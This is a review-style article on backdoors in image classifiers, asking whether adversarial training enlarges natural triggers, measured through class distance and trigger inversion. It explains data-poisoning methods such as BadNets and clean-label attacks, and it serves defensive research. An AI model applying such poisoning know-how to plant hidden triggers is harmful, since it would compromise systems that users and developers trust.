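# Limits of adversarial training as a defence against neural network backdoors

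## Backdoors, adversarial training and how trigger size is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a weakness that lets anyone who knows of it force a chosen wrong answer by making one fixed change to the input. In a network that recognises images, the change may be as small as a sticker in the corner of the picture. An attacker can create a backdoor by tampering with the training data or the finished network, but backdoors also arise in networks that nobody attacked. Adversarial training trains a network on deliberately altered versions of its examples, so that small changes to an input no longer change the answer. Researchers developed it to defend against a related weakness, adversarial examples, and have since studied how well it protects against backdoors. Their findings differ considerably, partly because they trained on different kinds of data and measured different things.

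### Image classifiers and their backdoors

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct labels on a large set of pictures. Much backdoor research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship, or ImageNet, whose pictures usually enter the network at 224 × 224 pixels. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it classifies correctly.

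*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard way to plant a backdoor. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images from a collection of handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and labelled the copies as a different digit. Training on the mixture raised the network's error on ordinary digits by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, the network returned the attacker's label nearly every time, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images for any of the 90 pairs of true digit and attacker's label. Gu and colleagues then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs and stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, which the detector classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

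The bright pixel and the Post-it note are triggers, meaning patterns or transformations that activate a backdoor. The stop signs are the victim class, whose images the attacker alters, and the speed-limit signs are the target class, to which the network assigns the altered images. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed. The attack success rate is the share of test images from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. A backdoor planted through poisoned data or a tampered model is called an injected backdoor.

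A natural backdoor arises in normal training, without an attacker. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for a patch that would work as a trigger on a publicly available VGG16 trained normally on ImageNet. A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, caused the network to assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single wrong class. Across 56 normally trained image and language models, they found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model, and they attribute them mainly to the composition of the training datasets. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, including brittle ones people wouldn't rely on, and a patch can easily imitate a brittle feature.

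All the examples so far are patch triggers, which overwrite a small region of the image. A whole-image trigger changes most pixels slightly. The simplest is the blend, for which Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give the formula

T(x) = (1 − α) · x + α · τ

where x is the input, τ is some fixed picture such as a cartoon, and α is a small number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel moves by more than α. Other whole-image triggers warp the picture a little, lay faint stripes over it, or pass it through a colour filter of the kind found in photo apps. They too can be natural as well as injected, as *DECK* (2022) reports.

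Attackers also differ in how they treat labels. A triggered cat with the label "bird" is plainly mislabelled, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes such dirty-label poison as often the easiest sort to detect. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that really do show birds, so the label "bird" is correct. The simplest version of this barely works. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that even at 25% poisoning, only one target class had an attack success rate above 50%. A network can recognise a clear picture of a bird by its wings and beak, so it has little need to learn a pattern in the corner. Turner and colleagues therefore applied small distortions that made the birds harder for the network to recognise but still recognisable to people, and then added the trigger.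 Because the bird's own features were now harder to use, the network learned the trigger instead.

### How a trigger differs from an adversarial example

The distortions in that attack were adversarial examples, used in an unusual way. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The change is tailored to that input and usually has no effect on another image. A trigger is a single transformation that works on most images of a whole class, including images the attacker has never seen. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Neural Cleanse*. An attacker with a trigger has nothing to compute during the attack, whereas an adversarial example requires a new search for each image.

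Adversarial examples and backdoors also differ in how visible the change to an image may be. Researchers studying adversarial examples usually require that a person see no difference. For a backdoor, Tao, Wang and colleagues require only that a person still recognise the object, which allows much larger changes. For example, a stop sign with a Post-it note on it is visibly altered but still recognisable. A universal adversarial perturbation is an intermediate case. It is a single faint pattern that causes most images to be misclassified, but not as any particular class.

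The size of a change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. Each norm uses a list of numbers giving the change in each colour value of each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value in the list, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

The choice of measure matters. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Faint noise might shift all of them by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, whereas a patch might turn 3 × 3 pixels from black to white.

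| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on every value | 0.031 | 1.7 | 96 |
| Black 3 × 3 patch turned white | 1 | 5.2 | 27 |

The patch is less than a third the size of the noise in the L1 norm but 32 times as large in the L-infinity norm. A defence against all perturbations that are small in one norm may therefore miss most of those that are small in the other.

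### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The usual form of adversarial training goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an opponent has done its worst to each example:

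min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and E the average over the data. S is the set of changes δ that the opponent may make, usually all those with an L-infinity norm of at most ε, the perturbation budget. A common value of ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum trains the network to withstand it. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no change within the budget could fool the network on that data.

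Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). For a single image, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
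3. Move every value by a fixed small step α in that direction.
4. If the result has left the budget, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, one round is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

with Π for the projection and ∇L for the gradient at x(t). Despite the name, the procedure climbs the loss. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image with its correct label, and the process starts again with the next batch.

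To test how well PGD approximates the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were similar, with no outliers. They concluded that other attacks that follow gradients would be unlikely to do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The success of adversarial training is usually reported as robust accuracy, the accuracy on adversarial examples within a stated perturbation budget. Against their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues' networks had a robust accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10.

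PGD perturbs each image separately, so the change it finds for one cat may have nothing in common with the change it finds for the next, and it never searches for a single trigger that works across images. Adversarial training still protects against triggers within its budget, to the extent that it works at all. If a network withstands every change within the budget on most images of a class, no trigger within that budget can make it misclassify most of that class, because the trigger would be a successful adversarial example for each image it flipped. This argument gives no guarantee against a black-and-white patch, which lies far outside an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Any protection against patches is a side effect, and its size has to be measured.

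### Class distance

For the size of the smallest trigger between two classes, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Orthogonalization*, introduced the term class distance. The distance from class a to class b is

‖a → b‖ = min over T of E ‖T(x) − x‖

where x runs over images of class a, and T over all the transformations that make the network classify images of class a as b. In words: among all the triggers that work from a to b, take the one that changes the images least on average, and report how much it changes them. A short distance means that a small, inconspicuous trigger exists. The definition makes no reference to how the trigger came about, so it applies equally to injected and natural backdoors.

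The distance between two classes depends on the direction. On a ResNet20, a small standard network, trained normally on CIFAR-10, Tao, Liu and colleagues measured 45 from airplane to car but 67 from car to airplane. The gap between car and deer was wider, with 92 from car to deer and 61 from deer to car. The distances differ because the two directions pose different tasks. To turn an airplane into a car, the trigger has to supply what the network treats as evidence for a car and outweigh the evidence for an airplane that is still in the picture. In the other direction, both kinds of evidence are different. Tao, Liu and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. If the images of each class are pictured as a cloud of points, the network's decision boundary runs between the clouds. Each distance is measured from the middle of the starting cloud to the boundary, which need not lie halfway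 between the two.

The measure describes the middle of the cloud and ignores its edges. Even when the class distance is large, a few images may be so close to the boundary that a tiny change tailored to each one would push it across. A network can therefore have large class distances and poor robust accuracy.

Class distance has an upper limit, because pasting enough of a bird over a turtle makes "bird" the correct label. The maximal class distance is the largest class distance a classifier can have for a pair of classes while remaining accurate. It should be smaller for cat and dog than for turtle and bird.

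### Finding the smallest trigger

The definition calls for a minimum over all transformations, which nobody can try out one by one. The practical substitute is trigger inversion: start from the finished network and search by optimisation for the smallest trigger that works on it. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues built to detect injected backdoors. They describe a trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ:

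x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 0 the original pixel stays, where it is 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two mix. The same m and Δ apply to every image. The search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

classification loss towards the target class + λ · ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images. The first term falls as more images go over to the target class. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, and it falls as the trigger shrinks. The number λ sets the exchange rate between them. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger kept working on more than 99% of the images while the mask became as small as possible.

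PGD fixes the size of the change and maximises the damage to each image separately, whereas trigger inversion fixes the success rate and searches for the smallest single change that achieves it across all the images. Wang and colleagues ran this search once for every target class and looked for a class whose trigger was abnormally small, because a planted backdoor lets a smaller change move images into its target class.

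Tao, Liu and colleagues used the same search to measure the distance between classes. For each ordered pair of classes, they drew 100 random validation images of the victim class, ran Neural Cleanse for 1,000 epochs, and required the trigger to flip 90% of the images. Because the search starts from random values, they ran it three times and kept the smallest result. They evaluated networks trained on clean data, adversarially trained networks and poisoned networks, so the longer distances they report after adversarial training also come from this search.

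To see how much the choice of images matters, they repeated the measurement on the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 with 100 different sets of 100 images. The mean over all pairs was 57.48 and the standard deviation was 4.56. For single pairs, the standard deviation ranged from about 2 to 7, so sampling does not explain the difference between 45 and 67 for airplane and car. Doubling the sets to 200 images raised the mean to 61.31. An increase is expected because a trigger tuned to fewer images can exploit their peculiarities.

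### What the numbers count

A trigger size of 57.48 is easy to misread because papers count colour channels differently. Tao, Liu and colleagues measure trigger size as an L1 norm summed over the red, green and blue channels, so a pixel that the trigger overwrites completely counts three times. In one ImageNet example, they convert a natural trigger from turtle to bird with a size of 615 to about 205 pixels, a square of roughly 14 × 14. Wang and colleagues use a single mask value for all three channels, so a white square of 4 × 4 pixels on a colour traffic sign has size 16 in their paper. It would have size 48 by Tao, Liu and colleagues' measure.

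For CIFAR-10 the conversion is less certain. The algorithm in *Model Orthogonalization* gives the mask the same shape as the input image, including colour channels, so 57.48 would amount to about 19 fully overwritten pixels, or 2% of the image. But the paper shows the division by three only for ImageNet-sized images, and the guide to Tao, Liu and colleagues' published code gives no unit for the table of distances. If the code used one mask value per pixel for CIFAR-10, 57.48 would instead mean about 57 pixels. This uncertainty doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, but comparisons with other papers can be off by a factor of three.

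Neural Cleanse measures trigger size slightly differently from the definition. The definition uses the change in the image, T(x) − x, which for a masked trigger equals m · (Δ − x). This depends on the image; a white patch, for example, does not change a white background. Neural Cleanse instead reports the size of the mask, which is the same for every image. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the mask is counted over all three channels, the mask size is always at least the L1 size of the actual change, so it can overstate the change but not understate it. Mask values can also be fractions, so a mask size equivalent to 19 pixels could come from a faint pattern spread over a hundred pixels rather than a solid block of 19.

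Tao, Liu and colleagues measured another CIFAR-10 network, of the Network in Network type, with Neural Cleanse and with a second inversion method, ABS. Neural Cleanse gave an average distance of 60.67 and ABS gave 166.12. The gap arises because ABS either replaces a pixel entirely or leaves it alone, while Neural Cleanse can also blend in a faint change. ABS therefore has fewer triggers to choose from, and the smallest of them can't be smaller than the smallest available to Neural Cleanse. Both numbers may be correct, since the two methods measure slightly different things. Tao, Liu and colleagues also measured three more versions of the network, each after a different treatment against backdoors.

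| Version of the same CIFAR-10 network | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 60.67 | 166.12 |
| Retrained on a trigger found by Neural Cleanse | 67.40 | 270.83 |
| After neural attention distillation, a repair method | 62.04 | 206.09 |
| After class-distance hardening | 121.64 | 490.25 |

Class-distance hardening, which Tao, Liu and colleagues propose, is further training on inverted triggers with correct labels. Neural Cleanse and ABS rank the four versions in the same order but differ widely on how much the triggers grow. The average enlargement from the distillation method is 4% by Neural Cleanse and 43% by ABS, and no fixed factor converts one set of figures into the other. A claim that a treatment makes triggers "twice as large" is therefore incomplete unless it names the inversion method.

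### Why a large reading can mislead

The size of any working trigger found by trigger inversion is an upper bound on the class distance, but the search can't prove that no smaller trigger exists. Finding a small trigger therefore shows that a network is vulnerable, while finding only large ones means either that there are no small triggers or that the search missed them.

The size of a planted trigger can be a loose upper bound on the size of the smallest trigger that works. Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a face-recognition network whose attackers had used a square patch covering 3,481 pixels. The search found a trigger of size 311, in a different part of the image, that activated the same backdoor. In another face-recognition network, the attackers' patch covered 576 pixels and the search found a trigger of size 171. Either network would have looked several times safer than it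 was if judged by the attackers' own trigger.

Inversion methods can make the same error. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) compares Neural Cleanse, TABOR and its own method, USB, on networks with known backdoors. For CIFAR-10 networks with a planted patch of 3 × 3 pixels, the average sizes of the triggers they recovered were 8.89, 10.06 and 12.02 respectively. The patch covers nine pixels, so if each pixel counts once, TABOR and USB on average found triggers larger than one known to exist. Neural Cleanse also judged five of 50 networks with a 2 × 2 patch to be clean. Xu and colleagues suspect that in such cases the search settled on a feature of the target class, such as the wings of an airplane, and never reached the planted trigger. They also show a run in which the pattern barely changed from its random starting point.

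A failed search for a trigger can even give a size that is too small. Neural Cleanse returned an average size of 0.0 for a backdoor whose trigger changes from image to image, and it missed all 15 poisoned networks. A mask of size zero leaves the image unchanged, so it cannot be a working trigger. A trigger's size is meaningful only alongside its success rate, which is why the 90% requirement of Tao, Liu and colleagues matters.

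The low standard deviation of 4.56 shows that the search gives consistent results, but a search that consistently misses smaller triggers would do so too. This problem is most serious when researchers compare a network before and after a defence, because the defence changes the loss surface on which the search runs. If the new surface is harder to search, the measured trigger size would rise even if the size of the smallest trigger hadn't changed. The agreement between Neural Cleanse and ABS is evidence that search difficulty isn't the whole explanation for larger measurements, but that check covered only one normally trained network and three treated versions of it, none of them adversarially trained. A large measurement would be more credible if researchers used more random starts and more than one inversion method.

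### Three uses of adversarial training

"Does adversarial training protect against backdoors?" is really several questions, because people apply the method in different situations and judge it by different yardsticks.

When the training data are clean and no attacker has tampered with the network, adversarial training can only affect natural backdoors. The relevant measurement is class distance, which shows whether the smallest triggers get larger and by how much.

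In another setting, an attacker has poisoned the data and the developer, unaware of it, trains adversarially from the start. Training then perturbs triggered images as well as clean ones, and the network sees the link between the trigger and the target class again on every pass through the data. Researchers report the planted trigger's attack success rate, since they want to know whether the network learns that trigger.

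In repair, the defender takes a trained network that already contains a backdoor and trains it further on a small amount of clean data. Tao, Liu and colleagues use 5% of the original training set when they test their own method for repair. The clean data doesn't contain the link between trigger and target, but that link is already stored in the weights. The defender judges the repair by how far the attack success rate falls and how much clean accuracy falls with it.

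A result from one of these situations is weak evidence about the others. Training that makes natural triggers larger in a clean network may not keep a planted trigger out, and a method that fails to keep a trigger out might still help to remove it later. The situations are easy to confuse in practice. In the second round of TrojAI, a series of competitions in detecting poisoned networks organised by the US research agency IARPA, many contestants raised false alarms because clean networks had natural triggers as small as the planted ones. From the third round on, the standards institute NIST, which produced the networks, used adversarial training to suppress the natural backdoors. NIST trained both clean and poisoned networks this way, so a policy adopted for the clean networks also affected how planted backdoors formed in the poisoned ones.

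## The view that adversarial training enlarges triggers but stops short of the maximum

Tao, Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training on clean data makes natural triggers larger, but still much smaller than they could be. Their main evidence is the class distances they measured for nine combinations of dataset and network, each trained once normally and once adversarially. They also offer a geometric explanation of why the growth stops early. The growth is well supported, at least for small images, but the explanation fits some of their numbers better than others.

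### How much the distances grew

The nine combinations cover four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and LISA (US traffic signs). Tao, Liu and colleagues trained the adversarial versions using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10, 0.03 on SVHN and GTSRB, and 0.1 on LISA. The distances below are averages over all ordered pairs of classes, and the last column gives the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version.

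| Dataset and network | Normal training | Adversarial training | Ratio | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 53.49 | 209.59 | 3.9 | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 60.67 | 189.49 | 3.1 | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 61.14 | 201.07 | 3.3 | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 57.80 | 195.90 | 3.4 | 42.3% |
| SVHN, Network in Network | 64.63 | 90.10 | 1.4 | 51.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 55.11 | 78.27 | 1.4 | 58.3% |
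| GTSRB, Network in Network | 56.93 | 88.51 | 1.6 | 68.7% |
| LISA, small convolutional network | 68.47 | 213.70 | 3.1 | 25.0% |
| LISA, ResNet20 | 72.05 | 215.07 | 3.0 | 36.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the average distance at least tripled, though clean accuracy fell by 14 to 17 percentage points. For the ResNet20, the smallest trigger grew from the equivalent of about 18 fully overwritten pixels to about 70, out of 1,024, if the sizes count all three colour channels. On SVHN and GTSRB the distance grew by only about 40% to 55%, which is still too much for the choice of images to explain. When Tao, Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on the normally trained SVHN Network in Network with 100 different sets of images, the mean was 69.25 and the standard deviation 5.42, so the 90.10 measured after adversarial training is well outside the usual range.

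CIFAR-10 differed from the other two datasets even though the budgets were very close, so the budget alone doesn't determine how much adversarial training affects triggers.

### The ImageNet triggers

For ImageNet, Tao, Liu and colleagues downloaded a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one from different sources, so this comparison is looser. The smallest trigger they found for changing a prediction from dog to cat had a size of 1,058 in the normal network, equivalent to a square of about 19 × 19 pixels, and 1,598 in the adversarially trained network, or about 23 × 23 pixels. Even the larger trigger covers only about 1% of a 224 × 224 picture.

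The triggers also looked different in the adversarially trained network. The dog-to-cat trigger resembled a cat's face, and the turtle-to-bird trigger included a beak. Tao, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to rely on more meaningful features. But in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) magnified shared perturbations computed on normally trained networks and saw dog heads, cat heads and birds in them. A recognisable trigger is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training has changed what a network relies on.

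Tao, Liu and colleagues take the order of the distances as a sign that adversarial training stops short of the maximum. Dogs look more like cats than turtles look like birds, so a network with the largest possible distances should need a smaller trigger from dog to cat than from turtle to bird. In the normal network, the dog-to-cat trigger was larger, at 1,058 compared with 615 for turtle to bird. Adversarial training enlarged both triggers, but the dog-to-cat trigger was still larger, at 1,598 compared with less than 1,200.

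This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on a few pairs of classes and on human judgments of similarity, which need not match trigger size. A beak is small and distinctive, so a small trigger resembling one might make a network classify turtles as birds even if its distances were as large as possible. Normally trained networks also sometimes get the order right. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet20, cat to dog was the shortest of all 90 distances, at 32, as one would expect, although frog to bird was nearly as short, at 33.

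Further training on inverted triggers lengthened the distances again, with little additional loss of accuracy, which is more direct evidence that adversarial training stops short of the maximum. The TrojAI competitions also support this view. In the fourth round, when NIST was already training its networks adversarially, the best contestant's detector still reported 32 clean networks as poisoned. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls such false alarms a primary concern and notes that an adversary could exploit the same natural weaknesses by inserting suitable triggers.

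### A small ball around each image, a large shift for the class

Tao, Liu and colleagues explain the shortfall by picturing each class as a cloud of points. Adversarial training bends the boundary between classes until it no longer cuts through a small ball around each point. This pushes the boundary away from the nearest points and lengthens the path from the middle of each cloud to the other side. But a trigger is one large shift that carries most of a cloud across the boundary at once, and clearing the small balls does not place the boundary where that shift would have to be as long as possible.

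On a CIFAR-10 image, a full-contrast 3 × 3 patch changes each of its 27 colour values by about 32 times what an adversarial training budget of 8/255 allows. The patch's change has an L2 norm of 5.2, while the largest change the budget allows across the whole image has a norm of 1.74. If the adversary may alter only the patch's 27 values, the largest possible norm is 0.16.

The budget cannot be raised far enough to cover the patch. With a budget of 0.5, the opponent could turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than chance.

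Even if a network withstood every change within the budget of 8/255 on every image, this would guarantee almost nothing about trigger size as Tao, Liu and colleagues measure it. A working trigger would have to change at least one colour value by more than 8/255, but it could leave the others unchanged, so its L1 size could be only about 0.031. The measured average of 209.59 is thousands of times larger, so nearly all of that size is a side effect of the training.

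An invented example shows that the goal of adversarial training can favour a network with smaller triggers. Suppose one colour value is 0 in one class and 1 in another, while 100 other values are all 0.45 in the first class and 0.55 in the second. A classifier that uses only the single value withstands any change below 0.5 per value, while one that averages the 100 values fails once each of them moves by 0.05. With a budget of 0.1 per value, adversarial training would therefore favour the single-value classifier. But a trigger can defeat that classifier with a total change of 0.5, compared with 5 for the averaging classifier. The networks in the table did not follow this pattern, since their distances grew, but the example shows why growth is not guaranteed and why its amount could vary so much between datasets.

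### Whether sharing is part of the problem

A trigger differs from the perturbations in adversarial training in its size and also in being shared by many images. Of the two, size seems to matter more. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove that, for any fixed set of allowed changes,

max over δ of E [ L(x + δ) ] ≤ E [ max over δ of L(x + δ) ]

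The left side is the loss from the worst single change applied to all images. The right side, which adversarial training reduces, is the loss when each image gets its own worst change. Adversarial training therefore also covers shared changes within the budget.

Some changes shared across images fit within the usual budget. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, computed a single pattern within 8/255 that cut a normally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to about 13%. Adversarial training addresses such patterns directly. It does not cover a patch that overwrites pixels, because that change exceeds the budget whether or not other images share it.

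Tao, Liu and colleagues' own comparison supports this reading. They also trained networks on shared perturbations, using Shafahi and colleagues' method. On GTSRB, with a budget of 0.03 for both methods, the average distance was 53.97 after training on shared perturbations, 56.93 for the normal network and 88.51 after ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, the shared perturbations had a larger budget, 0.05 against 0.03, but still produced smaller distances, with 69.31 against 90.10 for one network and 49.40 against 78.27 for the other. If adversarial training fell short mainly because it perturbs images one at a time, shared perturbations should have produced larger distances. Tao, Liu and colleagues suggest that the shared perturbations did poorly because they had no target class, so a single pattern could send images of one class to several others.

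Sharing may still matter less directly, because shared and individual perturbations seem to exploit different features. Park and colleagues tested this on a subset of ImageNet grouped into ten classes. They added a faint perturbation towards a randomly chosen class to each training picture, then relabelled the picture as that class, so that only the perturbation predicted the label. Networks trained on these pictures correctly classified 74.5% of ordinary test pictures when the perturbations were computed separately for each image, and 23.2% when they were shared. Guessing would give 10%.

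Individual perturbations thus contain a lot of subtle information about the classes, and shared ones contain much less. Park and colleagues checked whether this was because a shared perturbation has to divide its budget among several images. A perturbation of L2 size 6 shared by two images gave 57.1%, but an individual perturbation of half that size gave 76.6%, so dividing the budget does not explain the gap. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on the features that individual perturbations exploit. If triggers depend only partly on those features, some of what makes a trigger work would survive the training.

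### A linear illustration

The geometric argument is easiest to check for a classifier whose boundary is flat. The following is an illustration and not a model of a real network. Let the centres of two classes lie a distance D apart. The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary, and θ is the angle between the normal and the line joining the centres. The smallest shift that carries a centre across the boundary runs along the normal, and its L2 size is the centre's distance from the boundary. As long as the boundary passes between the centres, the two distances add up to the length of the joining line measured along the normal:

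‖a → b‖ + ‖b → a‖ = D · cos θ

Moving the boundary towards one centre shortens one distance and lengthens the other by the same amount, so only changing the boundary's angle can increase their sum. With D = 10, the distances add up to 5 at a tilt of 60 degrees and reach their maximum sum of 10 when there is no tilt.

Suppose that the images of each class fill a ball of radius 1 around their centre, and that adversarial training requires the network to label every image correctly after any shift of up to 1. Each centre must then lie at least 2 from the boundary. A boundary halfway between the centres and tilted by 60 degrees lies 2.5 from each, so it meets the requirement with half the maximal sum. Any tilt up to about 66 degrees also meets it, and the requirement does not favour one boundary over another within that range. The loss function slightly favours wider margins because it never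 quite reaches zero, but this effect weakens as the loss falls.

A larger budget would narrow the range. If every image had to withstand a shift of 3, each centre would have to lie at least 4 from the boundary. That would rule out any tilt above 37 degrees and guarantee a sum of at least 8. In this simple case the guaranteed distance rises steadily with the budget and levels off only at the maximum.

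*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) examines how a decision boundary comes to be tilted. If images hardly vary along some direction, tilting the boundary towards that direction changes almost none of the classifications, so training for accuracy does little to prevent it. In one example, the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along another, and tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of images. If the centres of the two classes were 10 apart, the same tilt would reduce the sum of their distances to the boundary from 9.9 to 1.6. A boundary tilted that far runs very close to the images, which adversarial training forbids by requiring the same classification throughout a small ball around each image. Adversarial training can thus remove the most extreme tilts and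 leave moderate ones in place, which would make triggers much larger but still well short of the maximum.

Tanay and Griffin also built a case with no harmful tilt. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned to ignore the noise. A picture from either class reaches the classifier's boundary only when its right half turns grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. The pictures measure 100 × 100 pixels, so each one is about 35 from the boundary in the L2 norm, half the distance of 71 between the class centres.

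Some tilt is worth keeping, however, because the untilted boundary halfway between the centres, which assigns each image to the class with the nearer centre, is seldom the most accurate on real data. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that does not. Only the second kind counts as a shortfall here, because the maximal class distance applies only to accurate classifiers.

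### Does training stop because it has met its goal?

The linear example suggests that adversarial training saturates: once every ball is clear of the boundary, nothing pushes the boundary further. This can't be the whole explanation on CIFAR-10, because training did not get that far. The ResNet20 had a robust accuracy of 42.8%, so for more than half of the validation images, either the image itself or some altered version within the budget was misclassified. Networks usually do better on the images they were trained on, but a network as small as ResNet20 is unlikely to have closed such a large gap. Its boundary probably still cut through many of the balls, so training could still push it further.

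Saturation fits the other datasets better. GTSRB and SVHN had higher robust accuracy than CIFAR-10 at almost the same budget, and their distances grew much less. Perhaps digits and traffic signs are distinct enough that a modest shift moves the boundary out of most of the balls, whereas CIFAR-10 classes lie closer together and need larger changes. The LISA results are also compatible with this, since LISA had a budget three times as large, low robust accuracy and a threefold increase in distance. But four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and they also differ in size and number of classes.

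Where adversarial training falls short of its goal, something else must limit the distances. One possibility is that the network uses capacity to protect fine details from erasure, which does little against triggers. Mummadi and colleagues observed that a perturbation made for one image can erase details of that image, such as the edges of a windowsill, as well as add details of another class. A perturbation shared across images, such as a trigger, can't erase details because their positions vary from image to image, so it has to add stronger patterns. A patch can cover whatever lies beneath it, but only in one small area.

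The wrong classes that PGD usually reaches may also matter. PGD raises the loss on the correct label without targeting a particular class, so an image tends to move towards the nearest wrong class. An altered image of a turtle is more likely to be classified as another reptile than as a bird, and the boundary between turtles and birds would then receive little training. This conjecture would explain why the turtle-to-bird trigger on ImageNet stayed so small, and researchers could test it by counting how often PGD reaches each wrong class during training.

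### Does the distance level off as the budget grows?

The shortfall is a plateau only if class distances stop growing as the perturbation budget rises. Tao, Liu and colleagues trained each network at a single budget, so their results can't show whether this happens. No published study seems to have measured class distance across a range of budgets.

The closest substitute comes from Mummadi and colleagues, who trained networks at nine budgets from 2 to 26 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then searched for the smallest shared perturbation, measured in the L-infinity norm, that left at least 75% of images misclassified. They trained on a mix of adversarial and ordinary loss, and the percentages in the table give the weight of the adversarial part.

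| Training budget | CIFAR-10, 70% | CIFAR-10, 90% | 200 ImageNet classes, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 45.8 | 50.6 | 28.9 |
| 14 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 30.1 |
| 22 | 95.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |
| 26 | 89.7 | 59.8 | 32.4 |

Even the smallest budget, 2, produced an ImageNet network that withstood shared perturbations up to a size of about 20. Park and colleagues saw something similar in a network trained with an L2 budget of 6. A shared perturbation computed on a normal network had no effect on it at any strength they tried, and they fooled it with a newly computed one of size 30. Adversarial training can therefore protect against shared perturbations well beyond its budget, as the growth in class distance also suggests.

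On ImageNet the returns then fell sharply, and raising the budget from 8 to 26 enlarged the smallest perturbation by only 12%. Part of this apparent plateau may come from the way Mummadi and colleagues count errors. Their 75% error threshold includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, and that share grew as the budget rose. To reach the threshold, a perturbation had to cause errors on about another 42% of the images at a budget of 8, but only about 30% at 26. This made the attacker's task easier, which would hold the measured size down even if the boundary had kept moving away. The CIFAR-10 results don't level off consistently. One column flattens above a budget of about 18, while the other jumps from 54.0 to 95.6 between 14 and 22.

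These perturbations also differ from the triggers used to measure class distance, because they cover the whole image and may lead to any wrong class. The lack of a target may not matter much for relative growth. Mummadi and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and adversarial training enlarged the smallest shared perturbation about threefold both with and without a target. The difference between a faint whole-image pattern and a patch is more serious, because the L-infinity norm barely reflects how few pixels a patch changes.

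The missing chart of class distance against budget would not be hard to produce. Gwinhen's *MOTH*, the public code for Tao, Liu and colleagues' paper, prints the distance between every pair of classes for a saved network, and they adversarially trained the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 in just under eight hours. Researchers would also need to report clean accuracy at each budget. Otherwise, if the distances levelled off, readers could not tell whether the boundary had stopped moving or the network had become too inaccurate for the distances to mean much.

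## The view that adversarial training strengthens planted backdoors

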